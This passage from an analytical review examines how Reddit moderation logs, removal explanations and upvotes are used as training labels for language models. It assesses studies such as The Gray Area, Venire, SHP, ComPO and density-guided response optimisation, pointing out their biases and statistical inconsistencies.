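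The argument from experience is more convincing when the harm comes from many comments together. A reply that only agrees with a post does no damage by itself, and a member who sees one in a survey may think removing it is petty. Two hundred such replies would bury the counterarguments the poster came for. Members' strong support for Rule 1 suggests that they value a forum without these replies, and they might accept strict enforcement to keep it that way. However, they may support the rule only because they underestimate by half how often moderators enforce it. To find out, researchers would need to tell members the true removal rate and then ask about the rule again.

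Sometimes moderators knowingly go against members' opinions. After reading the results, one moderator explained that the ban on accusations of bad faith "was adopted precisely because so many users disagreed" that such accusations are rude. The moderators may well be right that these accusations ruin debates. If so, a model trained on the removals would learn a useful rule for running a debate, but the developer couldn't say that members already believed in it.

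Members might still accept decisions that they wouldn't have made themselves, as players accept a referee's. Researchers use the term "perceived legitimacy" for this acceptance of an authority's right to decide. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) tested what affects it in an experiment with 93 American Facebook users. Each participant saw four contentious posts, each with a decision to remove it or leave it up. The researchers had chosen the decisions at random, but told participants that they came from a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants then answered five questions, for example about whether they trusted the process and whether Facebook should keep using it. The lowest and highest possible combined scores were 20 points apart.

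Expert panels scored about 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 points higher than algorithms. The researchers had expected juries to do best because they represent the users, but many participants worried that jurors would apply their own beliefs or had not been properly vetted. Agreement with the decision mattered far more, with scores about 7.4 points higher when participants strongly agreed than when they strongly disagreed. One of the five questions asked about satisfaction with the decision, so some connection between agreement and the score was inevitable, but separate analyses of each question gave consistent results. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation as more legitimate?* reports a similar result from an experiment with 607 TikTok users in Indonesia and Pakistan, where agreement with the outcome was the most consistent influence on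 perceived legitimacy.

These experiments weaken the comparison with a referee. If people judge a moderation process largely by whether they like its decisions, a developer can't assume that members endorse removals they disagree with just because a moderator made them. But Pan and colleagues left out volunteer moderators because those moderators' decisions depend on their community's norms. Members may be more forgiving of a volunteer they know from the forum than of an anonymous contractor.

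They may also be less forgiving. In interviews for *Factors Influencing Online Mental Health Forum Use*, a British study of people from ethnic minority backgrounds, some participants particularly trusted moderators who were qualified healthcare professionals, partly because they work within a wider ethical framework. Another participant said everyone compares moderators to "little dictators", who remove things because they dislike the person who posted them. Subreddit moderators don't need qualifications, so members have to judge their expertise mainly by the decisions they can see.

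## Who makes a removal: bots, moderators and their disagreements

The r/ChangeMyView survey treated "the moderators" as a single judge when comparing them with members. But a removal may come from a bot that matched a word, from one volunteer working alone, or from the last of several moderators who disagreed. A dataset that labels comments only as removed or kept doesn't record these differences, so a model trained on it would give a keyword match and a considered judgment equal weight as evidence of a community's norms.

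### What bots remove

By Reddit's count, moderators and their tools removed over 81 million posts and comments in the second half of 2025. Automated systems made 68.6% of these removals, and people made the rest, about 25 million. Other removals are made by Reddit itself rather than moderators. Van der Sar reports in *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop* that Reddit took down nearly 259,000 items after copyright notices in the first half of 2026.

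Bots and people tend to remove things for different reasons. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) collected 11.8 million public messages from January 2021 to December 2025 telling Reddit users why their post or comment was removed. Accounts with "bot" or "auto" in their names posted about 10.2 million of these messages, and moderators' personal accounts and shared team accounts posted about 1.6 million. The researchers used keywords to identify the reasons. The table shows the main reasons, each as a share of the messages that had an identified reason.

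| Reason for the removal | Bots | Moderators' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The author's account is new, unverified or has too few points | 5,601,000 (62%) | 268,000 (18%) |
| Wrong format or structure | 1,815,000 (20%) | 237,000 (16%) |
| Against the subreddit's rules or outside its scope | 783,000 (9%) | 437,000 (29%) |
| Low quality | 530,000 (6%) | 264,000 (17%) |
| Spam or scams | 306,000 (3%) | 232,000 (15%) |
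| Harmful or illegal content | 52,000 (0.6%) | 80,000 (5%) |

Most of the bots' explanations had nothing to do with what the person had written. A bot could remove excellent advice within a second because the poster's account was new. A model trained to predict such removals from the text might find no pattern, or might learn to avoid the subjects that newcomers tend to ask about. Only about 1% of the explanations concerned harmful content, though people often think moderation is mainly about removing it.

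These figures count explanations, and moderators can remove a comment without giving one. A bot can explain every removal automatically, so bots' share of the explanations (86%) is probably higher than their share of removals. Usernames also don't always show whether a bot or a person wrote the explanation, because a message from a team account may be automated.

Who removes a comment may also affect what its author does next. Zhou and colleagues estimated that people were more likely to cut back sharply on posting after a team account removed their comment than after a bot did. This held for every type of violation. They suggest that a bot's decision feels less like a personal judgment. The data are observational, but if the estimate is right, removals by people do more than removals by bots to change who keeps posting in a community.

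### One comment with three decisions

A subreddit can publish its moderation log by inviting an account called publicmodlogs to join its moderators. The account then reposts every action the team takes. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (Guo and Caine, 2025) found 340 subreddits doing this in October 2019. Most were tiny, with a median of about two people online at a time.

*The Gray Area* covers the 24 participating subreddits with the most moderation data, many of them political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism. Over five years, 783 human moderators and 67 bots took 4.27 million actions on 3.7 million comments. Bots took 44.1% of these actions, less than Reddit's figure of 68.6%, probably in part because the 44.1% covers approvals as well as removals.

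In the paper's example, AutoModerator removes a comment because it contains a listed word, a human moderator restores it, and another human moderator removes it again. Readers see only "[removed]", but the log contains all three decisions, including the disagreement between the two human moderators.

The researchers labelled each comment with the last action taken on it, since that decision determined what readers finally saw. Other choices are just as defensible for working out a norm. Counting only the human moderators gives a tie, while including the bot gives two to one for removal. A developer could also record a 50% chance of removal, or leave the comment out. Using the last action makes the label depend on who acted last, and another moderator might have reversed that decision.

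| What happened to the comment | Label from the last action | What the history is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| A bot removed it and nobody checked | Removed | The comment or its author matched a pattern |
| A bot removed it and a moderator restored it | Approved | A person read it and found it acceptable |
| A moderator removed everything under a post | Removed | A problem with the discussion, perhaps not with this comment |
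| A bot removed it, one moderator restored it and another removed it | Removed | The moderators disagree |

The paper counts a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on it. Disputed cases contain 13.54% of all actions, which the paper reports as "one in seven" cases. But every disputed case has at least two actions, so the 578,251 disputed actions involve at most about 289,000 comments, less than 8% of the total.

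The figures for bots' part in these disputes have a similar problem. The paper reports that cases involving a bot contain 46% of the disputed actions, and that a bot acted first and a human last in 87% of disputed cases. These can't both be right as described. If 87% is correct, disputes among humans alone make up at most 8% of the cases, and they would have to average more than 27 actions each to account for the other 54% of the actions. More likely, 46% is the share of disputed actions that bots themselves took. If a typical dispute is one removal by a bot and one reversal by a human, bots would start nearly all of the disputes but take a little under half of the actions.

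In 93% of cases where a bot acted first and a human last, the human directly restored something the bot had removed. In about four in five disputes overall, a person was correcting a bot. One filter, meant to block discussion of transgender topics, removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because it matched the letters "tren". Another removed a joke about body fat because its author called himself a "europoor", which the filter treated as racist.

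Moderators don't always make such corrections. In political subreddits, AutoModerator removed comments such as "I'm scrolling comments like an idiot" for containing an insult, and moderators rarely reversed these removals. They may have preferred a strict filter, or they may never have reviewed the removals. The log is the same either way, so a bot removal that no moderator reversed is weak evidence that any moderator agreed with it. A restored comment is much better evidence of what moderators accept.

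### What moderators dispute

Among comments with a stated reason, trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading, in which a group arrives from another subreddit to disrupt a discussion, were also more common in disputed cases. Moderators seldom disagreed about spam or formatting. Deciding whether someone is trolling requires a guess about what they meant, which isn't needed to check whether a title is too long.

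Complaints about moderators were another prominent theme in the disputed comments. Classifiers trained on removals had treated such comments as violations, sometimes regardless of what they said about the moderators. The logs show that these removals are often contested, at least in communities willing to publish their logs.

*The Gray Area* reports that almost 40% of comments entered the log because moderators had put a whole thread under review, rather than the individual comment. The paper first gives this figure for the 594,000 comments with a stated reason, but later applies it to the entire log. Even on the narrower reading, that is about 240,000 comments. If one moderator removes a thread's comments and another later restores them, every harmless reply in the thread becomes a disputed case.

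Moderators sometimes remove comments in bulk for reasons unrelated to their community's standards. One team announced that it was filtering all comments by default because of the "aggressiveness and unpredictability" of Anti-Evil Operations, an account run by Reddit staff. Reddit can replace a subreddit's moderators or close the subreddit, and the team was filtering comments to protect its subreddit from Reddit. It did not object to most of the comments it filtered.

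The researchers also compared the experience of human moderators who contradicted each other. In 11,587 pairs of opposite decisions, the moderator who reversed the decision had served on average 51 days longer than the one who made it (95% interval 37 to 65). The researchers interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. But 51 days is a small difference among people who joined over thirteen years, and the researchers had joining dates for only 60% of the human moderators.

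Senior moderators may also prevail because they have more authority. For *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight moderators about how their teams handle disagreement. One said that whoever does most of the work "gets to make the calls", partly because that person knows the community best. Long service may well improve a moderator's judgment, but a senior moderator's reversal doesn't show that the first decision was wrong.

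### How language models handle disputed comments

*The Gray Area* tested whether language models could predict the final decisions. The sample had 1,000 comments from each subreddit, half of them disputed, with equal numbers of approvals and removals in each half. Six models read each comment with the subreddit's name, description and rules, and decided whether to approve or remove it. Their scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for removals and approvals. In a balanced sample, random guessing scores about 0.5, and giving the same answer every time scores about 0.33.

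| Type of case | Range of scores across the six models |
|---|---|
| Undisputed, humans only | 0.58–0.61 |
| Disputed, with a bot involved | 0.56–0.60 |
| Disputed, humans only | 0.39–0.52 |
| Undisputed, with a bot involved | 0.38–0.51 |

Llama 70B scored highest on undisputed human decisions, at 0.61, but only 0.51 on disputes among humans. Qwen 32B scored 0.52 on those disputes, which is still about chance. None of the six models was among the strongest available in late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

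Scores on undisputed bot decisions may be low because a bot can act on something that isn't in the text, such as the age of the poster's account. The researchers tried to exclude such removals but acknowledge that some may remain.

To find out whether disputed comments are harder in themselves, the researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on the logs and calculated how much reading a comment helped it to predict the outcome:

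PVI = log₂(probability of the actual outcome after reading the comment) − log₂(probability of that outcome without reading it)

PVI stands for pointwise V-information. If half of all comments are removed, the probability of either outcome is 0.5 before the text is taken into account. When the trained model uses the text and gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.9, the comment's PVI is about 0.85. When it gives the actual outcome a probability of only 0.25, the PVI is −1, which means the text made the prediction worse. Comments that human moderators disputed had lower PVI than undisputed ones across almost the whole range.

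The paper concludes that these cases are intrinsically difficult and that more capable models may not help much. PVI can't support so broad a conclusion, because it depends on which model is used and what information that model is given. RoBERTa was given only the comment. The surrounding thread or similar past decisions might make some outcomes predictable, as precedents did for the model Jev in six large subreddits. But when a team is divided, extra context can't produce a single right answer, and a model could at most predict the division.

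### Political bias in removals

A large dataset would average out many random disagreements between moderators, but a political leaning shared by the whole team would push the labels in one direction. In *Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums*, Shen, Yoder and colleagues looked for such a leaning in Big Issues Debate, a discussion group on Ravelry, a social network for knitters and others who work with yarn. Moderators there usually cross out the offending part of a post but leave it readable, so researchers and members can both see what the moderators objected to.

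The researchers collected 350,376 posts from 2007 to 2017. Members of the group can tag a post "agree" or "disagree". The researchers classed someone as holding minority views if "disagree" tags outnumbered "agree" tags in most of the threads they had joined. In this group, these members were generally conservatives.

These members might have behaved worse than others. To allow for this, the researchers used a statistical model to identify the types of remark that moderators crossed out most often, such as personal judgments and sarcastic outbursts, and adjusted for how much of this each post contained. After the adjustment, the odds of moderation were 5.7 times as high for people with minority views.

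Shen and colleagues nevertheless call the impact negligible, because Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size, was only 0.13. It can be that small despite the large odds ratio because moderators left nearly all posts alone. If they crossed out 0.5% of posts by people with majority views, the odds ratio would imply about 2.8% for comparable posts by the conservative minority. Most conservative posts would still be left alone. But if conservatives wrote a fifth of all posts, they would account for about 58% of the moderated ones. A model trained on the moderated posts could learn to associate conservative opinions with breaking the rules.

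The cause may be flagging rather than the moderators. They review posts that members have flagged, and when someone in the majority posts an insult, fewer opponents are around to flag it. The complaints in the group are consistent with this, since most people who had been moderated accepted that they had broken a rule but pointed to similar posts that had not been moderated. The adjustment for behaviour may also have missed subtler kinds of rudeness. In any of these cases, a model trained on the moderation decisions would be learning from skewed labels.

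Huang, Choi and Wan (2024), in *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation*, examined removals in over a hundred local subreddits and found that moderators were more likely to remove comments that opposed their own politics. The data include more than 600 million comments, according to Çıtak (2024), in *Study reveals Reddit moderators are censoring opposing views in Subreddits*. These communities leaned left on average, but Huang told Godfrey (2024), in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, that the bias "is not limited to any one side".

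Members can still support biased removals. If most people in a subreddit share the moderators' politics, they may be glad to see opponents' comments removed. The removals would then reflect a standard that the majority endorses, though probably not one that a developer wants in a model for people of all political views.

### The same moderators in many communities

Combining removals from many subreddits reduces the influence of any single moderation team, but this works less well if the same people moderate several of them. Reddit used to let one person moderate any number of large communities. Its reason for changing this, given in *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet* in late 2025, was that "distinct communities require distinct leaders".

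Reddit's new limit allows each moderator to moderate at most five communities with more than 100,000 weekly visitors each, according to Dexerto's *Reddit removes subscriber counts to better show subreddit activity*. Reddit planned to begin the changes in January 2026 and start enforcing the limit in March, according to *Reddit makes major change to powerful mods amid r/Art drama*. Ars Technica's *Mods react as Reddit kicks some of them out again* quotes the company as saying that the limit affects only 0.1% of active moderators.

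That is a small share of moderators, but each of them helps to run at least six of the large communities that researchers tend to study. The finding that 96 or more of 100 subreddits would remove a certain kind of comment is weaker evidence of broad agreement if some of those subreddits shared moderators. The removals behind that finding date from 2016 and 2017, long before the limit, and even now one person can moderate five large communities and any number of smaller ones.

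### Sending likely disagreements to a panel

Most disagreement between moderators never reaches the log. If at most 8% of disputed cases are between humans, those disputes involve well under 1% of the comments in *The Gray Area*. Moderators disagree much more often when researchers show them the same comments separately. The rate was 14% in the r/ChangeMyView pilot and 23% in a study of another large subreddit that Koshy and colleagues cite. Those comments may have been harder to judge than average. But an r/ChangeMyView moderator said in an interview that colleagues are rarely even aware of one another's decisions, and another interviewee's team tries to back up its moderators even when it might disagree with them.

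Reviewing every comment twice would take too much of the volunteers' time. Koshy and colleagues therefore designed Venire, which adds panel review to Reddit's moderation queue. It predicts which cases the moderators would disagree on and recommends that several of them vote on those cases. Moderators can't see each other's votes until they have cast their own, and the majority decides.

Venire has to predict disagreement from a log in which most comments have only one decision. It does so by learning each moderator's habits. During training, the model reads a comment with a marker for the moderator who handled it and learns to predict that person's decision. It can then estimate how every member of the team would judge a new comment. If it expects a share m of them to favour removal, the chance that two randomly chosen moderators disagree is:

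D = 2m(1 − m)

If the model predicts that a team will split seven to three, D is 0.42. Its maximum is 0.5, when the predicted split is even. One weakness is that moderators choose which items to handle. If a moderator always avoids arguments about religion, the log is a poor guide to how they would judge one.

The researchers first simulated panels with 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, each of which five people had rated for toxicity. One rater's answer served as the initial decision. For comments sent to a panel, the simulation added a second rater's answer, and a third's if the first two disagreed. The researchers measured how often the result matched the majority of all five. The best strategy was to send panels the comments on which the first rater differed most from the model's predicted majority. Sending just over 30% of comments to panels this way worked about as well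 as sending them all.

In a second test, closer to real moderation, the researchers paid 34 Reddit users to apply r/ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness to comments from its moderation records. They gave the model only one person's label for each training comment. This time, about 60% of comments had to go to a panel to get nearly the full benefit. The model was 62% accurate at predicting whether people would largely agree on a comment, the same as the human raters.

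Sending the comments with the highest D to panels uncovered more disagreements but did little to make decisions more consistent. A panel is good at catching one person's unusual decision, but when a team is nearly evenly divided, the result still depends heavily on who votes. If five raters are split four to one, a single rater picked at random matches the majority 80% of the time, and a panel of three always does. If they are split three to two, a single rater matches the majority 60% of the time and a panel of three only 70%.

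The votes could be useful to a developer even then, because they would show how divided the team was, which ordinary logs usually don't. But they would still record only the moderators' views.

The researchers have tested Venire with moderators but have not deployed it. Six moderators from other communities each used it for about twenty minutes, as if they were new to the r/ChangeMyView team. They started panels when they were unsure, for instance about whether calling someone a Marxist is an insult, and often when the model's prediction differed from their own decision. They said the predictions didn't sway their view of a comment, though people can't always tell when something has influenced them. Some found the predictions a helpful guide to the subreddit's culture, and one called the model "a distilled version of past moderation decisions".

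Not every moderator wants more consistency if it means more work. In the earlier interviews, a woman who helps run a pregnancy support forum and has a full-time job and a child doubted that building consensus was always worth the effort. She agreed with enough of what the other moderator did, though not all of it.

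## Training models on votes and accepted posts

Votes, unlike removals, rank the comments that moderators leave up, and Reddit publishes the totals. Several teams have therefore trained models on votes instead of moderation logs. More recently, researchers have tried to infer what a community accepts using only the text of its surviving posts.

### Turning votes into preference pairs

Later work followed the example of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which contains 385,000 preference pairs from 18 subreddits. Most of these subreddits, such as r/askculinary and r/legaladvice, exist to answer questions. Each pair consists of two direct replies to the same post.

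Early replies have longer to collect votes, so a higher score does not always mean that readers preferred a reply. SHP therefore includes a pair of replies only if the higher-scoring one was not posted first. Suppose one reply is posted at noon and ends with 40 points, and another is posted at three o'clock and ends with 25. SHP leaves this pair out because the first reply's lead may come from its three-hour start. If the later reply had ended with 60 points, SHP would include the pair and mark the later reply as preferred.

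Both replies also need a score of at least 2, and every comment starts at 1. So even the rejected reply in a pair survived moderation and got more upvotes than downvotes from other users. This makes SHP a useful complement to removals, but it also means that the dataset contains no replies that most voters disliked. Stanford's researchers advise against using the data to reduce harm, and warn that the preferred reply is not necessarily the more factual one.

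In the invented bicycle thread, only the joke (+210) and the advice to glue the frame (+6) were still up. If the joke was posted after the advice, it would be labeled the preferred answer to a question about whether a cracked frame is safe. The label would be right about which reply voters liked more, but neither reply answers the question well.

A reward model trained on SHP picks the preferred reply in about 73% of test pairs. The researchers expect a model trained on one subreddit to do much worse on an unrelated one, such as when it goes from cooking to cars.

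### How timing and visibility skew votes

SHP's timing rule accounts for the advantage of being posted earlier, but not for other kinds of luck. A later reply may arrive just as the post reaches a bigger audience. On a busy post, Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, so a reply that drops below them has little chance of recovering. Voters can also see how others have voted.

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes an experiment on Reddit that measured the effect of earlier votes. Between September 2013 and January 2014, a program gave randomly chosen posts and comments one upvote, one downvote or nothing. Four days later it recorded their scores, and the researchers subtracted the artificial vote. The sample included about 93,000 posts and 96,000 comments.

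A single downvote lowered a comment's final score by 37.4% on average. A single upvote raised a post's final score by 11% but had no clear effect on the average score of comments.

One stray vote can therefore put a misleading pair into a dataset. If an early reply would have ended with 40 points and a later one with 30, SHP would leave the pair out. But if a random downvote lowers the early reply's final score by 37.4%, to about 25, the pair enters SHP with the later reply marked as preferred. A developer can reduce this risk by requiring a wide margin. At the average effect, a downvoted reply would have scored about 1.6 times as much without the downvote, so requiring the winner to have twice the loser's score would exclude this pair.

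*Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), an earlier report on the posts in Glenski and Weninger's experiment, estimates that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view. The estimate is rough and more than a decade old, but it suggests that votes, like posts, come from a small, active minority.

### Adding the community's name

A pooled dataset can also hide differences between communities, because an answer that does well on r/AskALiberal may do badly on r/Conservative. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) tried to preserve these differences by telling the model which community had voted. It used about 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits on finance, science, history, politics and gender. It followed SHP's timing rule and required the preferred reply to have at least twice as many votes as the other.

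The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small language model, on the preferred replies and then applied DPO to the pairs. ComPO, short for community preference optimization, puts the subreddit's name before the question in both stages.

The researchers first tested reward models, and giving them the subreddit's name raised accuracy only slightly, by 0.1 percentage points on science subreddits and by 1.2 points, from 63.3% to 64.5%, on gender subreddits. One reason may be that the question itself often indicates which subreddit it came from. In a later analysis, ComPO's advantage was smaller when a classifier could guess the subreddit from the question alone.

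In the main experiment, GPT-4 read pairs of generated answers and predicted which answer in each pair would get more upvotes in the subreddit. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which it chose the answer from the first model named in the row.

| Comparison | Finance | Science | History | Politics | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with the name, against fine-tuning without it | 49.6 | 50.0 | 55.2 | 50.4 | 52.2 |
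| DPO without the name, against fine-tuning without it | 56.1 | 55.3 | 62.9 | 58.2 | 55.1 |
| ComPO, against DPO without the name | 56.7 | 55.6 | 62.3 | 59.7 | 55.0 |
| DPO without the name, against fine-tuning with it | 58.2 | 57.4 | 65.4 | 61.4 | 56.2 |
| ComPO, against fine-tuning with the name | 58.4 | 57.4 | 64.8 | 62.0 | 56.2 |

The second row compares a model trained on votes with one that only imitated text. That text consisted of preferred replies, so it was also selected by votes. The row therefore shows what a model gains from a second stage of training that includes less popular replies. It doesn't show how votes compare with an unselected sample of posts.

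The last two rows cast some doubt on the benefit of including the subreddit's name. Against the same fine-tuned model, DPO did almost equally well with and without it. But when GPT-4 compared these two DPO models directly, it chose ComPO, the one with the name, 55% to 62% of the time. This may be because small differences in tone can decide between two similar answers but hardly matter against a weaker opponent. When the researchers gave ComPO the wrong subreddit, its answers won only 41% to 48% of comparisons, so it does make some use of the name.

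People judged the answers for eight of the subreddits. They favoured ComPO in 46.5% of cases and DPO without the subreddit name in 37.1%, and called the rest ties. The gap was widest on r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, while the results for history were mixed.

Kumar and colleagues wanted members of each subreddit as judges but could not recruit enough. Of the judges they used, 58% visited the subreddit at least occasionally, and the others browsed it for five to ten minutes first. All of them predicted which answer would get more upvotes, and did not say which they thought was better. ComPO is therefore somewhat better at writing answers that people expect to be popular, but the study did not test whether members would endorse those answers. The researchers also acknowledge that vote totals hide disagreement within a community.

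Popularity is a riskier goal on r/SuicideWatch, where people in crisis ask strangers for support. In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on the subreddit's top replies, then used DPO on pairs that set high-scoring replies against low-scoring ones or the model's own attempts. Paid raters recruited through Prolific gave the model's replies 4.36 for empathy and 4.47 for safety on a five-point scale, compared with 2.93 and 3.15 for replies by people on the subreddit.

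These ratings are weak evidence that the model learned the community's standards. GPT-5-nano, which had no such training, scored about the same. The raters were outsiders to the community. They did not rate the pre-DPO version of the model, so we don't know how much the vote pairs contributed. The model's replies were also much more formal than the community's, scoring 0.98 against 0.53 on an automatic measure, so the model was not simply imitating how people there write. Kim and colleagues warn that upvotes may reflect "what feels good to bystanders" more than what helps the person in distress.

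### Reading values from upvotes

Researchers can also use votes to describe what a community likes. In *VALUESCOPE*, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) drew on the return potential model, a method from 1960s social science that plots how much a group approves of each degree of some behaviour, such as rudeness or formality. They trained a model for each of 13 subreddits to predict a comment's votes from its text, the post's title and the time. On average, these models picked the higher-scoring of two comments 73.9% of the time.

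To separate style from content and timing, the researchers had a language model rewrite comments so that only one quality changed. In their example, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises the comment's formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and its predicted score from 2 to 5. They attribute the three-point increase to formality because the post and the time are the same.

The results mostly match expectations. In the politics subreddits, predicted approval was about the same for formal and neutral comments but fell steeply as comments became more casual. r/askscience rewarded supportive comments more than its parody, r/shittyaskscience, did. But these are predictions about rewritten comments that nobody voted on, and Park and colleagues note that their method leaves out moderators' role in shaping norms.

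In a larger study, *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) looked for values without choosing them in advance. They took 16,000 comments from 80 subreddits, half from 2016 and half from 2022, all scoring above their subreddit's 95th percentile. GPT-4o read each comment with the one it replied to and named up to three traits that might explain its popularity. After merging similar answers, the researchers had 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022. Two people checked a sample and found that 77% of the values GPT-4o had named were present in the comments.

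Humour and being relatable appeared in nearly every subreddit. Politeness and support were less reliably popular. Among subreddits with a statistically significant result, more prosocial language was associated with lower odds of a high score in 76% of subreddits in 2016 and 82% in 2022. A model trained to be uniformly kind and agreeable would therefore miss much of what these communities upvote.

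GPT-4o identified these values without any unpopular comments for comparison, so the list can't show whether humour is common among top comments because voters reward it or because people joke all the time on Reddit. Telling these apart would require running the same analysis on low-scoring comments and comparing the two lists.

Moderation also affects which values appear on the list. Goyal and colleagues note that r/science and r/legaladvice have rules against personal anecdotes and that "personal" was not among the values they found there. However, they had excluded removed comments, so votes and rules may appear to agree only because moderators removed the anecdotes before members could upvote them.

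In 135 cases, GPT-4o answered that the comment did not deserve its upvotes. The researchers sorted its explanations and found that 58 concerned offensive language and 25 concerned personal attacks or harassment. These comments were less than 1% of the sample, but they had survived moderation and reached the top 5% of scores. Moderators across Reddit remove personal attacks, so a model trained only on votes could learn to write attacks that a model trained on removals would avoid.

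### Recognising what a community values

Developers could skip the training and just name the community if language models could already predict what each community values. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits. Half scored above the 95th percentile for their subreddit and half scored below the 70th, and the models had to tell the two groups apart. The table shows the models' AUC, where guessing gives 0.5.

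| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Preferring the less toxic comment | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o, given only the comment and its instructions | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, also given the community's description and the parent comment | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned on the task | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned and given the same context | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, trained on all 15 subreddits together | 0.73 |
| ModernBERT, trained on each subreddit separately | 0.74 |

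Small models trained on a community's votes did better than much larger models given instructions. With simple instructions, the large models missed more than 80% of the valued comments. The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's errors and found that it often rejected comments for being short, flippant or profane, even where members liked that style. It also missed jokes that depended on a game's jargon. GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, the main models in this part of the study, are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may do better.

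The benefit of a separate model for each community is less certain. ModernBERT gained only 0.01 from separate models, much less than the variation between subreddits. But the communities reward different things. Prosocial language predicted high scores on advice subreddits and lower scores on those about games, science and politics. *PrefPalette* (2025), which predicts votes in 45 Reddit communities, also found that support communities reward empathy, while more combative ones reward sarcasm and directness. Its predictions were 46.6% more accurate than GPT-4o's.

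The best score in VASTU was an AUC of 0.71, from BERT trained on each subreddit's votes. That is modest, given that the researchers left out the comments between the two groups, which would be the hardest to classify. On removals from the same period, BERT classifiers for individual subreddits reached 0.90. The two tasks used different samples, but a gap this large suggests that a comment's text is a better predictor of whether moderators will remove it than of how many votes it will get.

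Luck is probably part of the reason. VASTU compares raw scores across a whole subreddit, without SHP's timing rule, so an ordinary comment in a huge thread can count as valued while an excellent comment in a quiet thread does not. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that visibility, timing and bandwagon effects influence the scores. Even a model that judged quality perfectly would therefore mispredict some of these labels.

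### Estimating acceptance from the posts themselves

Many communities have few votes or none. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, propose a method that needs only the posts. They start from the idea that responses a community accepts in similar situations tend to resemble each other, while unwelcome responses are more scattered. If so, a developer can prefer whichever of two responses has more close neighbours among past responses. The method has five steps:

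1. Convert every past context (a post or conversation) and every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. For a new context, find the most similar past contexts. The main experiments used the nearest 150.
3. Measure how close each candidate response is to the responses people gave in those contexts. This is its acceptance density.
4. Make a preference pair, with the denser candidate marked as preferred.
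5. Train the model on these pairs with DPO.

The third step uses a kernel, a function that gives a high value to a near neighbour and a value close to zero to a distant one. With the usual bell-shaped kernel, the density of a response x is:

density(x) = (1/k) × Σ e^(−dⱼ² / 2σ²)

Here k is the number of past responses, dⱼ is the distance from x to the j-th of them, and σ controls how quickly a neighbour's influence fades. Gerard and Volkova set σ from the median distance in the data.

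Suppose someone on the bicycle forum asks about a cracked frame, and the three most similar past threads contain two jokes and one piece of careful advice. A new joke is at a distance of 0.5 from each old joke and 2 from the advice. With σ = 1, the kernel gives 0.882 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.135 at a distance of 2, so the joke's density is (0.882 + 0.882 + 0.135) / 3, or about 0.63. New careful advice is at a distance of 2 from each joke and 0.5 from the old advice, so its density is (0.135 + 0.135 + 0.882) / 3, or about 0.38. The joke becomes the preferred response because people on the forum joke more often than they give advice.

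Gerard and Volkova first tested density on pairs from SHP, where they could check its choices against the votes. They compared it with a supervised reward model trained on SHP's labels. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each method picked the upvoted response.

| Subreddit | Density among responses from all contexts | Density among responses from similar contexts | Supervised model |
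|---|---|---|---|
| r/askhr | 68 | 71 | 75 |
| r/askbaking | 53 | 60 | 65 |
| r/askculinary | 51 | 57 | 72 |
| r/askhistorians | 60 | 72 | 74 |
| r/changemyview | 57 | 61 | 68 |
| r/asksocialscience | 59 | 64 | 80 |
| r/asksciencefiction | 49 | 65 | 72 |

Density in similar contexts identified the higher-scoring response in 57% to 72% of pairs, compared with 65% to 80% for the supervised model. Density was more accurate when the two scores were far apart. Its accuracy is impressive for a method that uses no votes, but it would still mislabel 43 of every 100 pairs from r/askculinary.

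The researchers then applied the method to communities without preference labels. These were eating disorder support groups on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums, and groups documenting an armed conflict on VK, a Russian social network. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model from 2023, and compared it with a version given ordinary fine-tuning on each community's text.

Three language models acted as judges and picked the density-trained model in 53.8% of comparisons for the Reddit groups, 55.3% for VK, 56.9% for Twitter and 57.6% for the forums. (The paper's text gives 58.8% for Reddit, which conflicts with its table.) Against the original model, which had no training on the community, it won 72% to 81% of the time. So imitating the community's posts was enough to get most of the improvement over the original model.

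### What density measures

In the SHP test, the reference pool for "acceptance density" contained every response in the training data, including those that voters had ranked lower. Despite its name, density therefore measured how typical a response was, not how close it was to responses the community had approved. It could predict votes because upvoted answers in these subreddits tend to resemble what people usually write in reply to similar questions.

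The SHP results give a rough idea of how closely approval follows what is typical on some question-and-answer forums. But SHP includes only responses that survived moderation and scored at least 2, so the test leaves out the replies that would best separate what is typical from what is approved, such as rude ones that many people write and most members dislike.

The comparisons also don't test simpler explanations for density's success. For example, if voters tend to prefer longer answers, and longer answers lie in denser regions, density could succeed without capturing much about a community's norms. On r/askhr, density was already 68% accurate when calculated without the question. A baseline that always chose the longer response would help show whether length explains the results.

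The researchers list upvotes, likes, reposts, replies and continued threads as signs of acceptance in the support groups and on VK. Some of these are poor signs of approval. For example, a dangerous post on an eating disorder forum may attract many replies because it alarms people.

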